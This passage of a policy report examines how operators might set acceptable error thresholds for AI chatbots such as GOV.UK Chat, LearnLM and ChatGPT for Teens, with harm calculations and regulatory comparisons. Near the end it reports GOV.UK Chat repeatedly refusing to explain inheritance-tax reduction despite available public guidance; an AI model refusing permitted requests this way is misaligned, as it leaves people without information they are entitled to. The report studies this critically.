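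An LLM judge that checks answers against a textbook might fail all such simplifications, and one told to be lenient about detail might pass them all. A better rubric would state the reader's age and fail a simplification only if it would lead that reader to a wrong answer or a bad decision. Under that rule, the statement about subtraction passes for the six-year-old and fails for the 13-year-old, and the one about antibiotics fails for anyone old enough to take medicine without asking. Teachers would still disagree about some cases, so evaluators should report simplifications separately from plain errors.

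Complicated answers can also fail young users. Common Sense Media compared ChatGPT's replies to the same mental health prompts before and after the launch of the teen settings, and found that the replies got shorter but their average reading level rose from about eighth grade (age 13 to 14) to nearly tenth grade. An accurate sentence about "electrolytes" doesn't help a 13-year-old who can't follow it, but that failure wouldn't show up in a hallucination rate or a count of omissions. If OpenAI now asks for plainer wording, it should measure the error rate again, because a model that avoids technical terms may also leave out the conditions that made its statements true.

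## How low a rate is low enough

A threshold is the highest error rate at which an organisation will launch a service or keep it running. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that the 2023 prototype fell short of the "highest level of accuracy demanded" for a site like GOV.UK. The version launched in 2026 was 90% accurate. Neither the launch announcement nor the pilot report gives the required accuracy as a number, so outsiders can't tell whether 90% comfortably exceeded an existing standard or became the standard because the system had reached it.

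An operator can set a threshold by matching the service people already use, by capping the expected harm, or by requiring near-perfection.

### Matching the existing service

If a chatbot makes fewer mistakes than the service it replaces, people are better off even if its mistakes are still common. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published by IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends comparing software's error rate with that of the people whose work it takes over.

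The difficulty is choosing the baseline. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask whether software should match the average person or the best one. Canadian tax agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 98% depending on the subject and who was calling, so the choice of baseline could make almost any chatbot pass or fail.

The right baseline also depends on what the user would otherwise have had. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of software that detects skin cancer. It should do better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check of high-risk patients, but a lower standard may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

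According to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". He may be right, but the pilot report gives no error rate for human staff, and the Government Digital Service states in its official record of the tool that there is "no comparable legacy process". Public Sector Network argues for comparing whole services instead of single answers. An adviser on the phone may be able to look up the caller's records, which GOV.UK Chat can't do.

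A fair comparison also needs large samples on both sides. Suppose assessors find flaws in 10% of 500 helpline answers and 8% of 1,000 chatbot answers. The difference is 2.0 ± 3.1 percentage points in the chatbot's favor, so the chatbot might be worse.

Even at the same error rate, helpline agents tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a chatbot may give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks. Because the chatbot repeats its error, the error is easier to fix once someone notices it, but more people may act on it first.

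### Capping the expected harm

A harm cap starts from the number of people who will act on a bad answer. Take a public chatbot with these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Share that are flawed | 10% | GOV.UK Chat's published figure, which includes incomplete answers |
| Share of flaws that are consequential | 20% | Assumption |
| Share of users who act without checking | 30% | Assumption |

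If each answer goes to a different person, the expected number who act on a consequential flaw is

10,000 × 10% × 20% × 30% = 60 people a day

Suppose the operator decides that six a day is the most it can accept. It could reach that figure in several ways:

| Change | Flawed | Act without checking | People a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 60 |
| Far fewer flaws | 1% | 30% | 6 |
| Far more checking | 10% | 3% | 6 |
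| Some of both | 5% | 6% | 6 |

The result also depends on volume. GOV.UK Chat received about 300 questions a day in its first seven weeks, which would mean about two people harmed a day on the same assumptions. The government announcement *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* mentions call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day and cites research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. Fifty thousand answers a day would mean 300 people harmed. A daily cap on the number of people harmed therefore becomes stricter as a service grows, even though a larger service also helps more people. A cap on the number harmed per 10,000 answers avoids this.

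The calculation leaves out what would have happened without the chatbot. If the same people had phoned a helpline with flaws in 20% of its answers, and had checked those answers no more often, 120 of them a day would have acted on a consequential flaw, so the chatbot would prevent 60 cases a day. If they had all read the official page correctly instead, the chatbot would cause 60 cases a day.

An overall error rate treats all consequential errors alike. Suppose errors harm 60 people, of whom 57 lose £50 each and three miss a deadline that costs them £2,000 each. Those three account for £6,000 of the £8,850 total, so preventing their errors would save more money than halving the overall rate would.

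Finally, multiplying the shares assumes that people check important answers no more often than trivial ones. The true number is lower if they take more care when money is at stake.

Despite these weaknesses, a harm cap still seems the best starting point for a new kind of service. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly conclude that where there is no earlier procedure to compare with, someone has to work out the possible harms and decide whether they are acceptable. To calculate the cap, the operator has to write down its guesses, which other people can then dispute.

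### The same calculation for a school tutor

For a maths tutor, a consequential flaw might be a false rule that spoils a pupil's later work. A supervised tutor adds another input, the share of flawed messages that the human supervisor fails to catch. All the values here are assumptions:

| Input | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that are flawed | 1% | 1% |
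| Share of flaws that reach the pupil | 20% | 100% |
| Share of those that are consequential | 20% | 20% |
| Share that pupils accept without checking | 80% | 80% |
| Consequential flaws accepted a day | 3.2 | 16 |

The 1% is deliberately higher than the 0.1% that tutors found in LearnLM's drafts, because nobody rechecked the drafts the tutors had approved. The 80% is higher than the 30% for the public chatbot because a pupil who can't solve a problem would have difficulty checking the solution.

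If the software is the same, supervision changes only the third input. To do as well without a supervisor, the tutor would need a flaw rate of 0.2% instead of 1%. In practice the flaw rate may change too, because LearnLM was given the worked answer and a homework helper usually isn't. If the lack of a worked answer raised the flaw rate to 10%, pupils would accept 160 consequential flaws a day.

Supervision can also weaken. IMDA warns that reviewing a high volume of output leads to lapses and decision fatigue. If busy tutors missed 60% of flaws instead of 20%, the supervised figure would triple to about ten.

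### How often people check

The 30% figure is the weakest input in the public chatbot's calculation. Analysis Group (2026), an economics consultancy, announced an article in which Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey review existing research on how people respond to hallucinated answers. They argue that researchers often confuse scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision).

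To calculate harm, we need the share of people who rely on an answer without verifying it. A survey that asks people whether they trust chatbots measures neither reliance nor verification. The woman who asked about the heating grant might doubt the £400 figure and still apply without checking it, or believe it and open the official page anyway to find the form.

Experiments suggest that a false answer can affect people even when they have better information. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, participants reviewed standardised information about medicines, received an AI reply with more or less severe hallucinations, and then chose a medicine. In the first of two studies, with 295 people, more severe hallucinations changed how participants understood a risk. This result doesn't show what share of a public service's users act on an answer without checking it.

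The Government Digital Service found that some early users of GOV.UK Chat saw little need to check its answers. Some trusted the GOV.UK name, some believed that only their own badly worded questions would cause errors, and others believed they would spot any inaccuracy themselves. The team responded by explaining hallucination when people first open the tool.

Warnings don't always work, even on professionals. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case and promised that it wouldn't happen again. His next sentence ended with citations to more nonexistent cases. Courts and journalists notice the lawyers who fail to check, so such cases don't show how common the failure is.

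Operators could use their own logs to measure how often people open the source links. The Government Digital Service analysed 4,764 user journeys in its website pilot, but its summary does not report this figure. The figure would be only a rough guide to how often people check answers, because someone can open a page without reading the relevant line. A follow-up survey asking people what they did next, and whether they had looked at the page first, would be more useful.

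Until someone publishes such a figure, the operator should try a range of values. The public chatbot's total is 20 people a day if 10% of users act without checking, and 160 if 80% do.

Users who don't check an answer bear most of the consequences if it is wrong. Which?, a British consumer organisation, explains that people who act on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owe the correct amount of tax and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice only in narrow circumstances, and one condition is that it was reasonable to rely on the advice. Which? thinks the app's repeated reminders to check make this defence unlikely to succeed. The reminders can therefore protect the government even if they don't change what users do.

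### Requiring near-perfection

Some errors are so serious that an operator may set a limit of zero. IMDA calls such limits "hard gates" and applies them to severe or irreversible harm. For illegal content and topics such as self-harm, it recommends a threshold of zero failures on the benchmark, though it concedes that an application that passes may still fail in unusual cases.

Demonstrating a very low rate also requires people to read many answers. By the rule of three, showing that a flaw rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 randomly chosen answers with no flaw among them. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

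Delaying an application's release until it is perfect also deprives people of its help. While Alaska's courts were still testing their assistant, for example, people settling an estate had to manage without it. Whether the courts were right to wait depends on how much help those people could get elsewhere and how bad the assistant's errors would have been.

Software can check helpline numbers, payment rates and filing deadlines against a list, so a near-zero error rate is more realistic for these facts than for a paragraph about who counts as a dependant. A limit of zero is sensible for wrong helpline numbers but unworkable for flawed answers in general.

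### What laws and standards require

None of the four main sets of rules gives a maximum hallucination rate.

| Rule | Status | Number, duty to measure, or neither |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems, not yet in application | Duty to measure and declare accuracy |
| US generative AI profile | Voluntary | Neither, but it recommends testing |
| Product safety standards for schools in England | Government guidance | Neither for factual errors, but suppliers should test their products |
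| Singapore's starter kit | Voluntary | Neither, but each organisation should set its own threshold |

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their use. The instructions for use must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so it should rise as the technology improves.

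These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make those already in use comply. The listed fields include education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A system that decides who receives a benefit would probably count as high-risk, while a chatbot that only explains the rules might not.

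A European technical standard on accuracy was still in draft when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote. They expect it to describe procedures and let the companies that supply the systems set the acceptable level of accuracy. Most suppliers will also assess their own compliance. A supplier could therefore choose the metric, test and threshold and then decide that it had passed, although the authorities could challenge that decision later.

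The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile in July 2024. RiskTemplate (2026), a risk-management site, reads it as calling for tests in the application's own subject area, with thresholds that decide whether the application launches. The organisation launching the application has to set those thresholds. NIST also acknowledges in the profile that it is "difficult to estimate the downstream scale and impact of confabulations" (its term for hallucinations). This difficulty is the main problem with any harm cap. The profile's parent document, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is under revision.

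Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards for England, last updated in January 2026, suppliers should test products with a realistic range of users and test each new version before release. Products should "consistently perform as intended" and should not express unjustified confidence. They should also give teachers data on how long each pupil uses the product and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them. The list of data for teachers does not include factual errors.

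IMDA's starter kit gives the most practical advice on thresholds. It rejects a universal baseline because a hallucination can do far more harm in a medical chatbot than in a poetry app. It advises organisations to set their threshold before testing, so that they can't move it to fit the results. They may adjust it afterwards if they can justify the change, for example because they have added another safeguard.

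The kit describes one threshold in use, from Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies, and by default it requires 95% of an application's replies to be safe. An application could therefore fail 80 prompts and still pass, although a single reply that might seriously mislead citizens would require investigation. Because the threshold applies to safety on hostile prompts, it does not set a limit on hallucinations in ordinary use.

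### Public services and services for young people

Two services with the same error rate may need different thresholds because they can differ in the risk factors IMDA lists. Harm tends to be more severe when minors are affected, and less likely when a person reviews the output. The table applies these factors to three services.

| | GOV.UK Chat | LearnLM trial on Eedi | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|---|
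| Who decides whether it is good enough | Government Digital Service | Google, Eedi and the schools | OpenAI |
| Unit of error | Answer that falls short of GOV.UK's content standards | Drafted message | None published for factual errors by teenagers' accounts |
| Severity | Lost benefits, tax penalties | False rule that affects later work | From wrong homework to unsafe health advice |
| Chance that someone detects an error | Moderate if users open the links | High for the tutor, low for the pupil | Low |
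| Human review before the user sees the answer | None | Every message | None |
| Published numerical threshold | None found | None found | None found for factual accuracy |

The ratings for severity and detection are judgements, not measurements. They suggest that the unsupervised service for teenagers needs the strictest threshold of the three, because it covers the widest range of subjects and its users are the least likely to catch a mistake. It is also the only one without a published factual error rate for its own users.

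The human review described in the official record of GOV.UK Chat is left to the user, who can check the linked pages. That is a reasonable safeguard for an adult with time to read them, but it would be a poor one for a 13-year-old.

### Reducing harm without a lower error rate

An operator that can't reach its threshold has other options besides a better model.

Narrowing an application's scope can lower its hallucination rate. In the council's topic sample, 14% of answers about benefits contained a hallucination, compared with 4% of other answers. If the application stopped answering benefits questions, it would give 10% fewer answers and produce 28% fewer hallucinations. Residents would still need to ask someone about benefits, so the gain depends on whether the council's staff give better answers than the application.

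**More abstention.** Suppose the chatbot with 10,000 answers a day withholds the 1,000 it is least sure of, and 400 of those would have been flawed. The number of people who act on a consequential flaw falls from 60 to 36 a day, but 600 people lose a sound answer. The confidence penalty used in benchmarks offers one way to set the cutoff. If a flawed answer does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

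GOV.UK Chat is so cautious that it repeatedly refused to tell a writer for Which? how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, even after she reworded the question as it had suggested. GOV.UK has general guidance on gifts and inheritance tax, so the refusals probably withheld information as well as advice.

Links to sources help most when an answer omits a condition, because the missing condition is often on the linked page. Which? found that an answer about rental income didn't mention that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and their actual expenses. A careful reader could have found this in the guidance. Links help less when the system has retrieved the wrong page, because a user who checks the answer against that page will find that they agree.

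**Human review.** If a reviewer needs one minute per answer, checking 10,000 answers takes 167 hours, or a seven-hour day for about 24 people. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take two or three people, but users would have to wait for those answers. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. The Government Digital Service found that satisfaction rose when it simulated faster replies. In the longer term, it plans to pass users to a department's staff where necessary.

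### Why GOV.UK Chat does not translate

GOV.UK Chat has no translation feature, although the underlying technology could provide one. According to Which?, the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate and thinks errors would damage the tool's reliability.

This standard is much stricter than the one for English, where 90% accuracy was enough to launch. A good argument for the difference is that the main safeguard in English is the link to the original guidance, which people who need a translation may not be able to read. In the harm calculation, the share of users who act without checking could therefore rise from 30% to nearly 100%, which would triple the harm even if the translation added no errors.

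But people who are refused a translation still need an answer. Some will ask a relative, and others a general chatbot, which may do worse in their language, as the American election study found for Spanish. Errors from these sources will not appear in GOV.UK Chat's figures. Canada's AI Answers does translate, and it scored similarly across languages on a small sample. A better test than a guarantee would be to have bilingual assessors mark a few hundred answers in each of the most requested languages, and to compare the results with what those users rely on now.

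### The case against a single threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue against a single legal limit, such as 5% for every chatbot. Such a limit would be easy for the public to understand, but they say it can't work because high-risk systems are too varied and every measurement already depends on choices about which errors matter. They cite a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could be about as accurate across the whole population.

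Hallucination rates are easy to manipulate. In a test by Valjakka and colleagues, one judge found a hallucination rate of 86% or 48% for the same answers, depending on its instructions. A company facing a 5% limit could lower its reported rate by counting claims instead of responses, leaving out omissions or testing on easier questions, without making its users any safer.

Leaving the acceptable rate unspecified is also open to abuse, because an operator that hasn't committed to a number can look at its results and declare them appropriate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that the law's flexibility leaves room for harmful choices, and ask providers to document their reasons. But documentation written after the test is weak protection, because a provider can make almost any result sound reasonable.

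The objection rules out a single threshold for all services, but each service could still publish its own. A regulator could require every public service to state its thresholds before testing, along with the definition of an error, the unit and the sample, and to set separate thresholds for risky topics. Companies would still sometimes choose lenient thresholds, but critics could compare them with those of similar services.

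The operator also has to decide in advance how to treat the margin of error. Suppose the council had set a limit of 6% for its chatbot. Its March estimate of 5.3% is below the limit, but the interval runs up to 6.4%. The council can keep the service running if only the estimate must be below the limit, but not if the whole interval must be. Narrowing the interval enough to meet the stricter rule would take roughly three times as many human marks.
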